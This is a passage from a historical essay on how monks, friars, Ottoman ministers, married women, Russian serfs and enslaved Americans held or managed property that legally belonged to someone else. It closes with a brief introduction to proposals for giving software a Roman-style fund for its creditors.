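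Al-Qudūrī explains why an endowment protected property. Once the endowment was valid, the property belonged to neither the founder nor the beneficiaries, and nobody could sell it. Suppose a vizier endowed a row of shops, with the income going to his children and, when his line died out, to the poor. If the treasury seized his estate, the shops would not be part of it. A European trust could shelter property in a similar way, although a trustee held title.

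Al-Qudūrī also records that the leading Hanafi jurists disagreed about when the founder ceased to own the endowed property. Abu Hanifa thought that the founder remained the owner until a judge ruled otherwise, unless he had made the endowment take effect at his death. An endowment that began at death might come too late for an official who feared confiscation. Abu Yusuf held that the founder's declaration was enough. Muhammad al-Shaybani required him to appoint a manager and hand the property over.

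Abu Yusuf also let the founder manage the endowment and keep its income, which Muhammad did not allow. In the bakery example, Abu Yusuf's rule let a minister give up title to the shops but keep control of them and their income. He did not need to trust a nominee, because nobody else held title.

This protection came with restrictions. The founder could not sell the shops to pay for an emergency or a better investment, and the income had to cover repairs before anything else. If he endowed a house for his son to live in, the son had to maintain it. If the son failed to, a judge would rent the house out and use the rent for repairs. Only land and buildings clearly qualified for endowment. Abu Yusuf allowed a founder to include the cattle and slaves that worked the land, and Muhammad allowed horses and weapons for war. Ottoman judges later accepted endowments of cash, after a long dispute, but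 the treasury could still seize much of an official's movable wealth.

Endowments were also safe only as long as the sultan respected the law. Mehmed II took over the lands of many endowments in the 1470s, and his successor, Bayezid II, had to return much of the land to calm the resentment.

### Were the ministers slaves?

Scholars disagree about whether kul like Sokullu were legally slaves. Yaqeen Institute's *Slavery and Emancipation in the Sharia* says they were. It classes both Sokullu and Derby, an enslaved man in Jamaica, as slaves because each was another person's property, though it finds their treatment so different that comparing them seems almost immoral. It adds that Hanafi law, unlike Jamaican law, could force an owner to free a slave he had badly mistreated.

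One argument that the kul were not legally slaves is that the sultan recruited many of them from his own Christian subjects, whom Islamic law protected from enslavement. On this view, the levy was a form of conscription, and "kul" described a man's relationship to the sultan rather than his legal status.

A minister like Sokullu does not fit al-Qudūrī's rules on slaves well. Under those rules, a slave could not make gifts, let alone endow land, because he owned nothing. If ministers' endowments were valid, their founders must have owned what they gave. The sultan's permission might explain a minister's marriage, since a slave could marry with his master's consent, but it less easily explains his ownership of property.

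Confiscation is weak evidence that kul were slaves. Al-Qudūrī treats a licensed slave's goods as his master's, subject to the creditors' claims, so a master needed no special procedure to take them. The sultan also confiscated the estates of tax farmers like Hacı Hasan, who need not have been kul. It is more likely that ministers were owners in their dealings with everyone except the sultan. A merchant could sell to a vizier as he would to any rich man. But the sultan could execute the vizier without trial and take his property, and in that respect a grand vizier was hardly more secure than a Roman treasurer.

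In 1838, Mahmud II issued a penal code for officials that prohibited confiscation without a judge's ruling. The reform edict of 1839, which began the Tanzimat period, abolished confiscation for everyone. According to Arslantaş, it ended then because the sultan had regained power over the provinces in the 1820s and needed it less. If that is right, officials got secure property because the sultan no longer feared them, not because they had grown strong enough to demand it.

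## Monks, friars and married women in Europe: property held in another's name

An Ottoman minister who founded an endowment gave up title to his shops so that the treasury could not take them. In medieval Europe, monks and friars gave up title for religious reasons, and English wives lost title to much of their property when they married. Many of them still managed substantial property. Some of the arrangements that friars and wives used are also part of the history of the modern trust.

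### Dead in law, busy at the market

English common lawyers treated a man who took monastic vows as dead. His heir inherited his land at once, and his will took effect. Land he would later have inherited from a kinsman went to the next relative in line. The monastery got nothing, because land could not descend to a dead man. Bracton, the leading English law book of the thirteenth century, compares monks with villeins, unfree peasants under their lords' power.

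Judges could not always treat monks as legally dead, because monks still committed and suffered assaults. A person assaulted by a monk sued both the monk and his abbot, while a monk who was assaulted sued jointly with his abbot. The abbot apparently received any damages due to the monk and paid any that the monk owed.

A monk could not make a contract for himself, but he could make one as the abbot's agent, and he often represented the abbot in court. In a large abbey, officers such as the cellarer and almoner bought and sold on a large scale, and their dealings could bind the abbot. The cellarer often presided over the courts of the abbey's manors as well. He had about as much control as Boris had over the bakery, and he could also bind the owner, as Dina could.

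Outsiders had to be careful about which monk they dealt with. Under a law of King Alfred, anyone who left goods with a monk without the permission of the monk's superior had no remedy if the goods were lost. Later rules made the superior liable only if he had expressly authorised the monk. A monk's appointment to an office such as cellarer presumably reassured merchants in the same way as a Roman slave's appointment to a shop.

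With his abbot's permission, a monk could also serve as executor of a will, and in that role he could sue his own abbot for a debt. Lawyers had a riddle about when a man could sue his own executor. He could if he had owed money to a monastery, become a monk there and later been elected abbot. His vows had passed his debts to his executor, and as abbot he could claim them for the monastery.

The abbot could stop a monk's dealings whenever he liked. The king's courts treated the abbot as an absolute ruler and would not hear a monk's complaint about anything short of killing or maiming. If a monk escaped, royal officers returned him. Monks sometimes united against their abbot and fought him in the papal court for years, but a monk acting alone could do very little.

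A cellarer had fewer reasons to steal than a Roman slave manager, because he had no lawful children to provide for and did not need to buy his freedom. Some monks still kept private wealth, which church law treated as one of the worst offences a monk could commit.

### Friars who owned nothing, even together

A monk owned nothing, but his abbey could be very rich. Francis of Assisi wanted his friars to own nothing even as a group. They still needed churches, books and food, so in 1245 Pope Innocent IV took title to the things they used. Nicholas III worked out the details in 1279 in the bull *Exiit qui seminat*, translated into English in *Papal documents relating to Franciscan poverty* (Kilcullen and Scott, 1996).

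Nicholas distinguished ownership, possession, usufruct (a right to a thing and its produce), the right of using, and "simple use of fact". He argued that people can live without the first four but not without simple use, such as eating food and wearing clothes. A friar who read a book had permission to read it but no right he could assert against anyone. Nicholas thought the pope was the obvious owner of what the friars used, because a son acquires property for his father, a slave for his master and a monk for his monastery, and the pope was the friars' special father.

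Money was harder, because the friars' Rule forbade them to accept coins, even through someone else. Under Nicholas's scheme, a donor who wanted to pay for a book gave the money to an intermediary. It still belonged to the donor, who could take it back at any time until the intermediary spent it. The friars could explain what they needed and urge the intermediary to be honest, but they could not manage the money or sue him if he kept it. If any was left over, they had to either return it or ask the donor's consent to spend it on something else.

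Similarly, the friars had to refuse a field that a will left them to farm, but they could benefit from a field that a will ordered to be sold for their needs. When they sold a book, an agent appointed on the pope's behalf received the money and spent it for them.

Unlike a Babylonian slave, who could take a debtor to court, the friars could only appeal to a dishonest intermediary's conscience. They also depended on the continuing goodwill of donors. Yet they built many large churches in the towns of Europe. Donors who believed that helping the friars would help their own souls had little reason to take the money back.

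In December 1322, in the bull *Ad conditorem canonum*, Pope John XXII renounced the title to the friars' goods that the papacy had held since 1245. He complained that holding it brought the Church no benefit, and he argued that the arrangement was legally impossible for many of the goods. He restated the argument in a 1329 text attacking Michael of Cesena, the deposed head of the order. Kilcullen and Scott also translate this text.

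John started from a Roman definition of use as a right to use another person's thing while preserving its substance. A tenant can live in a house and then hand it back. But eating bread destroys it, so nobody can have a right to use bread that someone else continues to own. John thought friars could not claim to have a simple use of fact either, because an act of eating does not exist before or after it happens, or even as a complete thing while it is happening, and nobody can "have" what does not exist. He concluded that a friar who lawfully ate bread must own it, alone or with others.

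He supported this with the Church's rule against charging interest. A landlord could charge rent because he still owned the house while the tenant used it. A lender gave up ownership of the coins and later received an equal sum, so he could not also charge for their use.

Michael replied by citing the Acts of the Apostles, where the first Christians shared everything and called nothing their own, yet ate bread and spent money. He also argued that, by John's reasoning, every monk who ate his dinner would become an owner and break his vow. John answered that other orders admitted to owning things collectively, and that a monk ate the common bread just as two people can eat a loaf they own together without dividing it.

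Another friar, Bonagratia of Bergamo, delivered the order's formal protest at the papal court in January 1323, as Töpfer recounts. He argued that natural law allows people to use things without owning them, just as a horse eats oats it does not own.

Pope John XXII was right that nobody can borrow a loaf, eat it and give it back, but the friars were not claiming a right to the loaf. A dinner guest eats with his host's permission, which the host can withdraw until the food is gone, and it would be odd to say that the guest comes to own the food by eating it. The argument also doesn't show that the friars owned their houses and books, which survive being used, as John's own example of a lease implies. John made a better, practical point when he complained that a pope who drew no income from the friars' goods and rarely decided anything about them owned them in name only.

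The friars also argued that one pope could not undo what earlier popes had settled. John rejected this in 1324, in another of the British Academy's *Papal documents relating to Franciscan poverty*. A Roman master could threaten to take his slave's fund away, whereas John hurt the friars by refusing to remain the owner. They could live without property only as long as somebody else agreed to hold title.

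### Land "to the use of" someone else

The friars who reached England in 1224 used property held by local owners. According to British History Online, they rented a house in Oxford in 1225 from Richard the Miller, who within a year gave it to the town for their use. A few years later, the citizens raised 43 marks (£28 13s. 4d.) to buy another. Donors in London also gave plots of land to the city for the friars' use.

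Lawyers said the town held the land "to the use of" the friars. The phrase comes from the Latin *ad opus*, meaning "on behalf of". Historians have sometimes credited the Franciscans with inventing this device, the forerunner of the trust. Zartaloudis (2012), in *Theories of origin as to the progenitor of the trust*, thinks they more likely adopted a device that families were already using. The early charters support this view. In the 1080s, long before Francis was born, a royal steward called Eudo agreed to hold land from Ramsey Abbey to the use of his sister Muriel.

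Such arrangements depended on the honesty of the person who held title. In a case recorded in 1224, a man leaving for the Holy Land entrusted his land to his brother to hold for the use of his sons. When the man died, his eldest son asked for the land, but the uncle refused. They settled the lawsuit by taking half each.

The royal courts had no regular remedy for someone in the son's position. By the early fifteenth century the chancellor, the king's chief minister and usually a bishop, was providing one. He summoned the people who held title, the *feoffees*, and ordered them to do what conscience required. The Ames Foundation prints a petition from a man whose father's feoffees had refused to hand over the family land and said they would keep it "to their own use". The man asked the chancellor for help because he could recover nothing at common law.

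Once the chancellor would enforce a use, a landowner could safely avoid feudal dues by giving his land away. At common law he generally could not leave land by will, so his heir inherited it when he died. If the land was held by military service, his lord was then entitled to payments. If the heir was a child, the lord also had wardship. He took the profits of the land until the heir came of age, and he could sell the right to arrange the heir's marriage.

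Suppose the land brings in £100 a year and the heir is a boy of nine. The lord keeps the profits until the boy is twenty-one, about £1,200 in all, less whatever he spends on the boy's upkeep. If the father has instead transferred the land to four friends, called feoffees, to hold for his use during his life and then as his will directs, they still have title when he dies, so nobody inherits the land and the lord gets nothing. The family has to add new feoffees before the old ones all die, because the last survivor's heir would inherit the title, and a lord could claim wardship over that heir.

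In 1502, a senior lawyer named Frowyk recalled that by the late fifteenth century most of the land in England was held by feoffees, who had legal title but held it for someone else's benefit. He also said that the man for whom they held it had, at common law, "no more to do with the land than the greatest stranger in the world". Yet this man usually lived on the land, collected the rents and perhaps kept the deeds, so buyers could easily mistake him for the owner. A statute of 1484 dealt with this by letting him sell the land without his feoffees. But he still could not sue in his own name if someone trespassed on it.

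### The Crown tries to close the device

The king lost the most from uses because he was lord of so much land. *The Origins of the Statute of Uses* (Hannay, 2025) reconstructs Henry VIII's attempts to recover the lost revenue. Henry reached a compromise with thirty peers, probably by early 1531, that would have let landowners leave two thirds of their military land by will while he kept his right of wardship over the rest. The House of Commons refused a bill along these lines in March 1532, and Henry warned its members that he would "search out the extremity of the law".

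Lord Dacre died in September 1533 with his land in the hands of feoffees, and the Crown made his estate a test case. Under heavy royal pressure, the judges ruled that nobody could leave a use of freehold land by will. This endangered every title that had ever passed by will. The Commons gave way and passed the Statute of Uses in 1536.

The statute gave legal title to the person who had the use. If four friends held land to the use of Thomas, Thomas became the legal owner, and when he died his heir inherited the land and owed the usual dues. According to the preamble, reprinted in the Maryland State Archives' *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland*, uses had deprived lords of their wardships and widows of their dower (the share of a husband's land that a widow held for life), and buyers could hardly be sure of the land they had bought.

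But the statute did not cover leases, or arrangements in which the feoffees had active duties, such as collecting rents and paying them to someone. Hannay traces the modern trust to gaps like these. Losing the power to leave land by will also angered landowners, and Wikipedia's *Statute of Uses* lists the statute among the causes of the Pilgrimage of Grace, the northern rising of 1536. In 1540, Parliament let landowners leave two thirds of their military land by will, the same share as in the king's compromise with the peers.

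Lawyers later added a second use. A landowner gave land to Adam, to the use of Bernard, to the use of Clara. The Statute of Uses moved title from Adam to Bernard, and in 1557 the common-law judges held that title went no further, so Clara had nothing. During the seventeenth century, the chancellor's court began to make Bernard hold the land for Clara. The Crown had less reason to object by then, and hardly any after 1660, when Parliament abolished military tenures and their dues.

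Clara was much better off than the crusader's son because a court would make Bernard pay her if he kept the rents, even though he had title. The owner had once had the power to stop the person without title, but the chancellor had replaced that power with a duty to serve her. Henry VIII, even with the support of Parliament and the judges, removed that protection only temporarily.

### Husbands and their wives' debts

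Uses had deprived many widows of dower, but trusts later became the main protection for a wife's property. Wives needed this protection because of coverture, the rule that merged a wife's legal existence into her husband's. William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) that "the very being or legal existence of the woman is suspended during the marriage".

Marriage made a husband the owner of his wife's money, furniture and earnings. He managed her land and took the income, but could not sell the land permanently without her consent. She could not make contracts, or sue without him. Unmarried women and widows could own property, make contracts and sue, so a widow who had run a shop for years could lose it by remarrying. When a magazine paid the novelist Elizabeth Gaskell £20 for a story in 1850, she told a friend that her husband had calmly buttoned the money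 up in his pocket.

But a wife could bind her husband to a contract. If they lived together, the courts presumed that he had authorized her to buy necessaries (food, clothes and other household goods suited to their position in life) on credit. A grocer who supplied a merchant's wife could therefore sue the merchant, much as the miller could sue Anna for Dina's flour.

A husband could withdraw this authority. In *Manby v Scott* (1663), a mercer sold fine cloth on credit to a wife who had left her husband, although the husband had told him not to. Most of the judges held that the husband did not have to pay. But a husband who drove his wife out without support remained liable for her necessaries, whatever he told the shops.

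In *Debenham v Mellon* (1880), the House of Lords held that a husband living with his wife was not liable for what she bought on his credit if he had privately forbidden her to do so. He did not have to warn the shopkeeper unless he had led the shop to believe that he would pay, for instance by settling earlier bills. This put more of the risk on the shopkeeper, who could not know about a private ban, than Roman law did, since a Roman master had to post a notice to limit his manager's authority.

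### Trading as a single woman in London

Some towns let a married woman trade in her own name. The *Liber Albus*, a collection of London's laws and customs compiled in 1419, provides that a wife who practised a craft in which her husband took no part was bound by her dealings as if she were single. If a supplier sued her and won, she could go to prison until she paid, but the supplier had no claim against her husband or his goods.

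A silk merchant could supply her on her own promise because he could sue her and have her imprisoned for debt. Boris lacked this standing when he asked the miller for credit. The custom also suited a husband who wanted his wife to earn money without putting his own business at risk. In 1765, the Court of King's Bench accepted that such a trader could be made bankrupt.

The custom did not extend far beyond the city. In *Beard v Webb* (1800), the judges held that a creditor could not sue a married woman trader in the national courts at Westminster without also suing her husband. A woman who supplied customers in Bristol could not rely on a court there to treat her as single.

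### Property that a husband could not touch

Families with money used trusts. A bride's father might transfer £5,000 to trustees, who invested it and paid the income to her for her "sole and separate use". From the seventeenth century, the Court of Chancery regularly enforced such terms against husbands. This kept the income from the husband and the capital from his creditors. The wife could usually sell or pledge her interest. If she relied on it to borrow, her creditors could claim against the fund but not against her personally.

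This was close to the Roman action *de peculio*, which also limited liability to the fund. But a slave's master owned the fund and could withdraw it, whereas a wife could sue her trustees. Her husband's creditors also had no claim on her fund, a protection that the peculium probably lacked.

Because she was free to dispose of the fund, her husband could charm or bully her into signing it away. In *Pybus v Smith* (1791), a young wife pledged her settlement for her husband's debts soon after the wedding, and Lord Thurlow, the chancellor, reluctantly enforced the bargain. Lawyers then took up a clause that Thurlow had helped to devise, the restraint on anticipation, which barred a married woman from selling or pledging income before it fell due. This removed her husband's reason to press her to sign, but it also kept her from using the money to finance a business.

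How secure a married woman's income was depended on its legal form, as the case of the writer Caroline Norton shows. She had separated from her husband, George, in 1836. In 1848, he signed an agreement to pay her £500 a year in return for her help in raising money from a trust. Her mother died in 1851 and left her about £480 a year, on terms that prevented George from taking it. George then refused to keep paying the £500. He pointed out that the agreement did not bind him, because a wife could not make a contract with her husband.

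Norton was left with £480, about half of the £980 she had counted on. Her earnings from writing also legally belonged to her husband, George. In 1853, a coachbuilder she had not paid sued George, who called her publishers and bankers to testify about her income. The coachbuilder lost on a technicality, because the work dated from before George stopped paying her. If the deed had been properly drafted, a trustee could have sued George on it. Norton used her experience to campaign for changes in the law.

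Most wives had no trustees. A common estimate is that about one marriage in ten had a settlement, because lawyers and trustees were worth paying for only if there was enough property to protect. A laundress's husband could still collect her wages from her employer and spend them on drink.

### The reforms of 1870 and 1882

Parliament began with the Married Women's Property Act of 1870, which let a wife keep what she earned from her own work, savings from those earnings, and legacies of money up to £200. Her husband still got most of what she had owned before the wedding.

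The same Act freed him from the debts she had taken on before they married. A dressmaker could buy £100 of silk on credit and marry a week later. Her husband would then own the silk without being liable for the debt, and if she had no separate property, the merchant could not collect from either of them. In 1874, Parliament made husbands liable again, up to the value of what they had received from their wives.

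The Act of 1882 went much further. From 1883, a married woman could own and sell any kind of property without a trustee, make contracts and go to court alone. If she traded separately from her husband, she could become bankrupt.

Parliament extended the old idea of separate property to every wife, so her contracts bound her property but did not make her personally liable. In *Palliser v Gurney* (1887), a creditor lost because he could not show that the wife had owned any separate property when she made the contract. Parliament removed that requirement in 1893. The restraint on anticipation lasted longer, so some wives had a comfortable income that their creditors could not touch until it was due. Married women did not become personally liable for their debts, as other people were, until 1935.

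## Russian serfs and enslaved Americans: business under laws that forbade it

A Russian serf who bought a field had to put it in his lord's name. If the lord kept it, no court would hear the serf's claim, whereas by the eighteenth century an English wife could ask the Court of Chancery to make her trustees pay out income they had kept from her. Serfs bought fields anyway, and some bought mills, workshops and other serfs.

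Serfs were peasants whom the law bound to a noble landowner. *Правовой статус крестьян и Великая реформа 1861 года* (Kuznetsova 2015), a study of their legal status, lists the legal restrictions on their business. In 1730 the government forbade them to acquire land or buildings and gave them six months to sell any they owned. In 1734 it forbade them to open factories. From 1761 they could not sign bills of exchange or take on debts without their lord's permission, and from 1762 they needed it to join a merchant guild.

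The last two rules left the decision to the lord. Kuznetsova explains that lords would have been the first to lose money if serfs had lost all legal capacity, so they had an interest in widening it. The government later relaxed the other bans, again leaving the decision to the lord. An 1818 decree let serfs open factories if their lord and the Ministry of the Interior agreed, and from 1842 they could take on contracts without a deposit if their lord guaranteed them.

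Lords profited from their serfs' trade because they could charge a successful trader higher dues. Many also had markets on their land. According to Stanziani, 413 of Russia's 1,143 rural fairs were on nobles' estates in 1760, and 1,615 of 3,180 were in 1800.

### Buying land in the count's name

The Sheremetevs, one of the richest noble families, owned about 300,000 serfs in seventeen provinces. Their village of Ivanovo, north-east of Moscow, became a centre of cotton manufacturing, where serfs ran the factories and employed other serfs. Serfs' land purchases are easier to trace at Voshchazhnikovo, a Sheremetev estate of about 3,500 people.

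Broadstreet's *The Demand for Extra-Local Forms of Dispute Resolution* describes how a serf there bought land in the lord's name and the lord's administration then signed it over to him. The central office, in St Petersburg or Moscow, kept the deeds in case of a dispute. The estate charged fees for drawing up and registering land transfers, as it did for wills, loans and marriage contracts.

Under state law, the same field therefore belonged to the lord, while the estate's files recorded it as the serf's. According to *Economy and society in rural Russia*, a study of Voshchazhnikovo, serfs there could sell, rent out, mortgage and bequeath substantial holdings.

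Those rights depended on the estate's own courts. By default, the village commune settled disputes between serfs, but from the late eighteenth century more and more serfs at Voshchazhnikovo paid to take their cases to the lord's administration. Officials collected evidence in the village and sent it to the central office in St Petersburg, which decided the case. Serfs had often accused the commune's leaders of embezzling funds and renting out common land for their own profit. The officials in St Petersburg did not know the parties and had overruled village leaders before in favour of poorer serfs.

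Tracy Dennison's *Contract enforcement in Russian serf society, 1750-1860* (2013) finds that this service allowed people of different ranks to make many kinds of contract with one another. But the poorest serfs could not afford it, and no serf could appeal to an authority outside his own estate. In an example from Broadstreet's *Serfdom, the State, and the Problem of Enforcement*, a Voshchazhnikovo serf asked his lord to act against a competitor from a neighbouring estate. The lord sympathised but refused, because a quarrel with the other landowner would bring everyone "great unpleasantness".

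Broadstreet also reports that there is no recorded case of the lord abusing these purchases or taking the land back. This evidence comes from the lord's own archive, which would probably contain few complaints of theft by him. But serfs kept paying to register their purchases for decades, which they would have been unlikely to do if he regularly seized the land. He also had little to gain from seizing it, because one field meant almost nothing to a family with 300,000 serfs, and taking it would have warned other serfs to hide their savings.

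Serfs elsewhere could not count on this. Dennison found that some estates were highly coercive, while others came close to a rule of law. A smaller landowner with heavy debts might well have preferred to seize a serf's mill rather than collect dues from him for the next twenty years.

### Serfs who bought serfs

Some serfs also bought people in their lord's name. Morozov (2019), in *Еще раз о крепостных людях ростовских крестьян*, studied the practice among market gardeners near Rostov, in Yaroslavl province. Count Vladimir Orlov's rules for the village of Porechye allowed it if the buyer was of good character and told the bailiff. In 1802 the village's 1,880 peasants held 225 bought people, about one for every eight peasants. By 1834 the number had fallen to 127, and 44 of the 392 households had at least one. Most of the bought people were women who worked in the house and gardens. Peasants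 often bought men to send to the army in place of their own sons.

These purchases could come with written terms. In 1830 a peasant widow, Pelageya Dunaeva, bought Avdotya Onofrieva in Orlov's name for 324 roubles and agreed to free her after thirteen years. After serving half that time, Avdotya could leave or marry if she paid back half the price.

Because the count legally owned the people his peasants bought, his officials had a say in how the peasants treated them. In 1808 a bought serf named Anna Ivanova ran away from a peasant named Rudakov. The bailiff found that Rudakov's jealous wife had been beating her, and advised that the family was not fit to keep bought servants. The count's office in Moscow ordered that Ivanova be sold to someone else, which removed her from the household but left her a serf.

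Legal title mattered most when the buyer became free. Ivan Korolev gained his freedom in 1820 and became a merchant in Rostov. Eight years later, a widow and her two daughters who worked for him asked to be freed, and he petitioned for them. The count refused, and the women remained the count's serfs.

Another peasant, Sapozhnikov, agreed in 1829 to pay 4,000 paper roubles for his own freedom and his family's. The office told him that his serfs would pass to the count unless he paid another 5,000 roubles for them, though he had presumably bought them once already. The count had let him use his purchases for years, and charged him for them when he was leaving and would no longer pay dues.

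Some peasants acquired serfs without a nominee. In 1800 a landowner named Vralov handed a serf and his wife to a peasant, Timofei Onuchin, "in perpetual possession", with the right to leave them to his heirs. Two district court clerks witnessed the contract, and the town's broker registered it. Morozov suspects that Vralov was settling a debt.

### What the manufacturers paid to leave

Rich serfs at Ivanovo had even more to lose. Sheremetev freed the manufacturer E. I. Grachev in 1802. Histories of Russian industry usually say Grachev paid 135,000 roubles and also had to leave his works, his land and his own serfs to the count. If they are right, he lost everything he held in the count's name.

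According to Smith's *Manumission and the Making of a ‘Russian Manchester’*, no other Ivanovo serf was freed for more than twenty years after that. The young Count Dmitry Sheremetev took control of his estates in the mid-1820s. In 1824 he agreed to free an educated serf named Nikitenko, under pressure from Nikitenko's well-connected friends. In 1827 the Garelin brothers became the first of a new group of Ivanovo manufacturers to buy their freedom, and others followed on similar terms. By 1855 Sheremetev's office was sending notices to all his estates inviting anyone who wanted freedom to make an offer.

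Smith thinks the count may have come to see serfs differently, but finds it just as possible that he wanted the money. Either way, the manufacturers could run a business for twenty years and employ hundreds of people, but the date and price of their freedom depended on the count, an heir born after Grachev had gained his own freedom.

### The laws of 1848 and 1861

If a lord or his heir refused to honour a purchase, the serf had no legal remedy. Serfs could not sue nobles, and under the penal code of 1845 a serf who made a forbidden complaint against his lord faced up to fifty strokes of the rod. Land bought in a lord's name was legally part of his estate, so the serf could also lose it when the lord died, sold the village or went bankrupt.

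A decree of March 1848 let serfs buy land, houses and shops in their own names, with their lord's certified consent. Rozinskaya (2025), in *Эволюция прав собственности на землю непривилегированных сословий Российской империи*, a history of landholding, finds that the decree changed little, because the lord could still take his serfs' property at any time and they still could not sue him. A lord who meant to cheat a serf could also refuse consent. The decree was more useful against a lord's future heir or creditor, who would at least find the serf's name on the deed if the lord had consented. The government withdrew the decree in December 1858.

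The statute that abolished serfdom under Alexander II in 1861 gave peasants the land they had bought in their lord's name, once the lord confirmed the purchase or one of the new local tribunals ruled in their favour. It barred peasants from suing over what their lords had done before emancipation, but made an exception for these purchases. A peasant could therefore take his former lord before a tribunal over a field, which he could not have done a year earlier. This counts against the view, cited by Kuznetsova, that the statute still left the matter to the lord's discretion, although the officials who first heard such claims were themselves local nobles.

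### Southern bans, and who ignored them

American slaveholding states passed similar laws. South Carolina's code of 1740 forbade slaves to buy and sell on their own account, keep boats, or raise horses, cattle, sheep or hogs for themselves, on pain of losing them. In 1782 Virginia's legislature complained that many owners let slaves hire themselves out in return for a payment, and it banned the practice. Mississippi fined an owner $50 for letting a slave "go at large and trade as a freeman" or grow his own cotton.

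Legislatures kept passing such laws because owners kept breaking them. The best-known example is the case of Frederick Douglass, later a leading abolitionist. In Baltimore in 1838 he arranged with his master, Hugh Auld, to find his own work caulking ships. He paid Auld three dollars every week, whether he had work or not, and bought his own food, clothes and tools. The arrangement was equivalent to the Babylonian mandattu. Auld got $156 a year without feeding or supervising him, so a fine of $50, as in Mississippi, would have cost Auld less than four months' payments. Auld ended the arrangement that summer, after Douglass went away for a few days and paid him late, and Douglass escaped to the North within weeks.

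Owners were much more eager to enforce the laws against white shopkeepers who bought cotton or corn from slaves without a written permit, because they suspected that the goods were stolen from their own barns. Most legislators, magistrates and jurors in plantation districts owned slaves or depended on people who did, and they overlooked illegal trade when slaveowners profited from it. Russian lords had even less need to break the law, because it allowed serfs to do business with their lord's consent.

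Slaves and serfs traded despite the bans, but the bans left their profits without legal protection, so a slave who prospered still depended on the owner who had allowed it.

### Simon Gray and Benjamin Montgomery

In 1835 Andrew Brown, who ran a lumber business at Natchez, Mississippi, hired a slave named Simon Gray from his owner. The historian John Hebron Moore reconstructed Gray's career from the firm's papers. By the mid-1840s Gray was its chief boatman, taking flatboats of lumber down the Mississippi to New Orleans with crews of ten to twenty men. Some were slaves, and others were white rivermen, who regarded Gray as their employer. He kept their accounts, lent them money and sometimes paid their wages. On the way he sold lumber to planters, quoted prices, gave credit and collected what they owed.

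Like Dina at the counter of Anna's bakery, Gray could commit the firm to a sale, but he had far more control than she did. From 1853 he lived more or less as a free man, though never legally freed, and he carried sand to New Orleans to sell for himself. Much of this broke Mississippi law, but neither Brown nor Gray's owner had any reason to report it, because Brown had an excellent captain in Gray and the owner had been paid for his hire. Gray could have disappeared in New Orleans with the firm's cash, but he had a family in Natchez and a position there that few Black men in Mississippi, free or enslaved, could have matched.

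Benjamin Montgomery came closer to having his own credit. Joseph Davis, a planter and elder brother of the future Confederate president Jefferson Davis, bought him in 1836. In 1842 Montgomery opened a store at Davis Bend, a loop of the Mississippi below Vicksburg, where slaves could trade chickens, eggs and firewood for dry goods. According to Janet Sharp Hermann's history of the plantation, *The Pursuit of a Dream*, Davis guaranteed the first consignment of stock. Montgomery paid for it and then bought on his own credit from wholesalers in New Orleans. He earned enough to pay Davis for his wife's labour, so she could work in their own home.

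The wholesalers could not have sued Montgomery. They presumably filled small orders before larger ones, as the miller could with Boris, and relied on knowing that a rich planter backed the store. In one respect, Davis's protection gave Montgomery more room to do business than legal freedom would have. Mississippi History Now's *A Contested Presence* reports that state law barred free Black people from selling groceries or liquor to the public.

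In the 1850s Montgomery designed a propeller for shallow water, but he could not patent it, even in Davis's name. The attorney general ruled in 1858, in another slave's case, that a slave could not patent an invention and that his owner could not patent it for him, because the owner had not invented it.

### Property that everyone knew about

Most slaves who owned anything had a few animals and a crop. The best evidence about them comes from the Southern Claims Commission, which Congress set up in 1871 to compensate Southerners who had stayed loyal to the Union and whose supplies its army had taken. It received 22,298 claims for about $60 million and paid about $4.6 million. Hundreds of the claimants had been slaves when the army took their property.

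Claimants had to prove that they had been loyal, that they had owned the goods and that the army had taken them. Ownership was difficult for former slaves to prove, because the law had barred them from owning anything. The commission's agents asked them how they had got the property, where the money had come from, who their master had been and, if he was not a witness for them, why not. Neighbours, relatives and sometimes the former master then testified about who had owned the hogs or other property.

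Dylan Penningroth used this testimony in *The Claims of Kinfolk* (2003) to explain how people without legal title kept property. In his account, they made ownership public by keeping animals in their own yards, marking them, and buying and selling in front of others, so that relatives, neighbours and masters knew what belonged to whom. Relatives had often helped to raise the animals or grow the crop and had claims of their own, so the property also tied families together. On the Georgia and Carolina coast, slaveholders set a fixed daily task, and slaves could work for themselves after finishing it. Slaveholders generally respected what slaves earned this way, partly because it saved on food and gave people a reason not to run away.

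The claims of former slaves in Liberty County, Georgia, were modest. The historian Philip Morgan found that they averaged about $357 and ranged from $49 to $2,290. The average was about a fifth of the price of a prime field hand in Georgia in 1860. One claimant, Paris James, listed a horse, eight cows, sixteen sheep, twenty-six hogs and a wagon.

Claimants had reason to exaggerate, and the commissioners often awarded less than they asked for. The claims also covered only what an army could use, so they leave out most cash and furniture. But the testimony of former masters is hard to dismiss. A planter who said that the hogs were his slave's was admitting that he had broken the law for years. He was also giving up any claim to them himself, though few planters could have proved their loyalty to the Union, which a claim required.

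Custom protected a slave's hogs from his neighbours, and usually from his master, as long as the master found it worth respecting. But the slave could still lose them to the master's creditors, a buyer of the plantation, or soldiers who assumed that everything on it belonged to a rebel.

### Who owned Brierfield?

A dispute also arose over Brierfield, a plantation at Davis Bend. In the 1830s Joseph Davis had let his brother Jefferson, later president of the Confederacy, clear and run it, but never gave him title. In 1866 Joseph sold Brierfield and his own plantation, about 4,000 acres together, to Benjamin Montgomery, who was by then free, for $300,000, payable over several years. They kept the sale quiet at first because Mississippi had just restricted freed people's right to hold land in the countryside.

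Joseph died in 1870. His heirs claimed that Brierfield had been his and that the money still owed for it was therefore theirs. Jefferson Davis sued them, lost, and appealed. In 1878 the state's supreme court gave him the plantation, largely because he had openly held it as his own for many years. Meanwhile, floods and low cotton prices had left the Montgomerys unable to keep up their payments, and the Davis family took back the rest of the land soon afterwards.

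Jefferson Davis held Brierfield much as Paris James held his cows. He used it for years with the consent of the legal owner, his brother, and everyone nearby thought of it as Davis's. When his brother's heirs disputed his claim, Davis could go to court.

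## Proposals to give software a fund like the Roman slave's

The New Orleans wholesalers who supplied Benjamin Montgomery's store knew that a rich planter backed it. A company that takes an order from a computer program cannot sue the program, and may not know who is behind it or whether they can pay. Since 2008, several lawyers have suggested adapting the Roman solution by giving the program a fund from which its creditors could collect.

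### Computers as slaves, trustees and persons

The comparison between computers and slaves is older than that, and it was first about control rather than debt. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of research on intelligent machines, wrote that owners expect a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that these qualities conflict because the more intelligent a slave is, the more he insists on doing things his own way. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) quotes the remark and traces how other scholars later took up the comparison.

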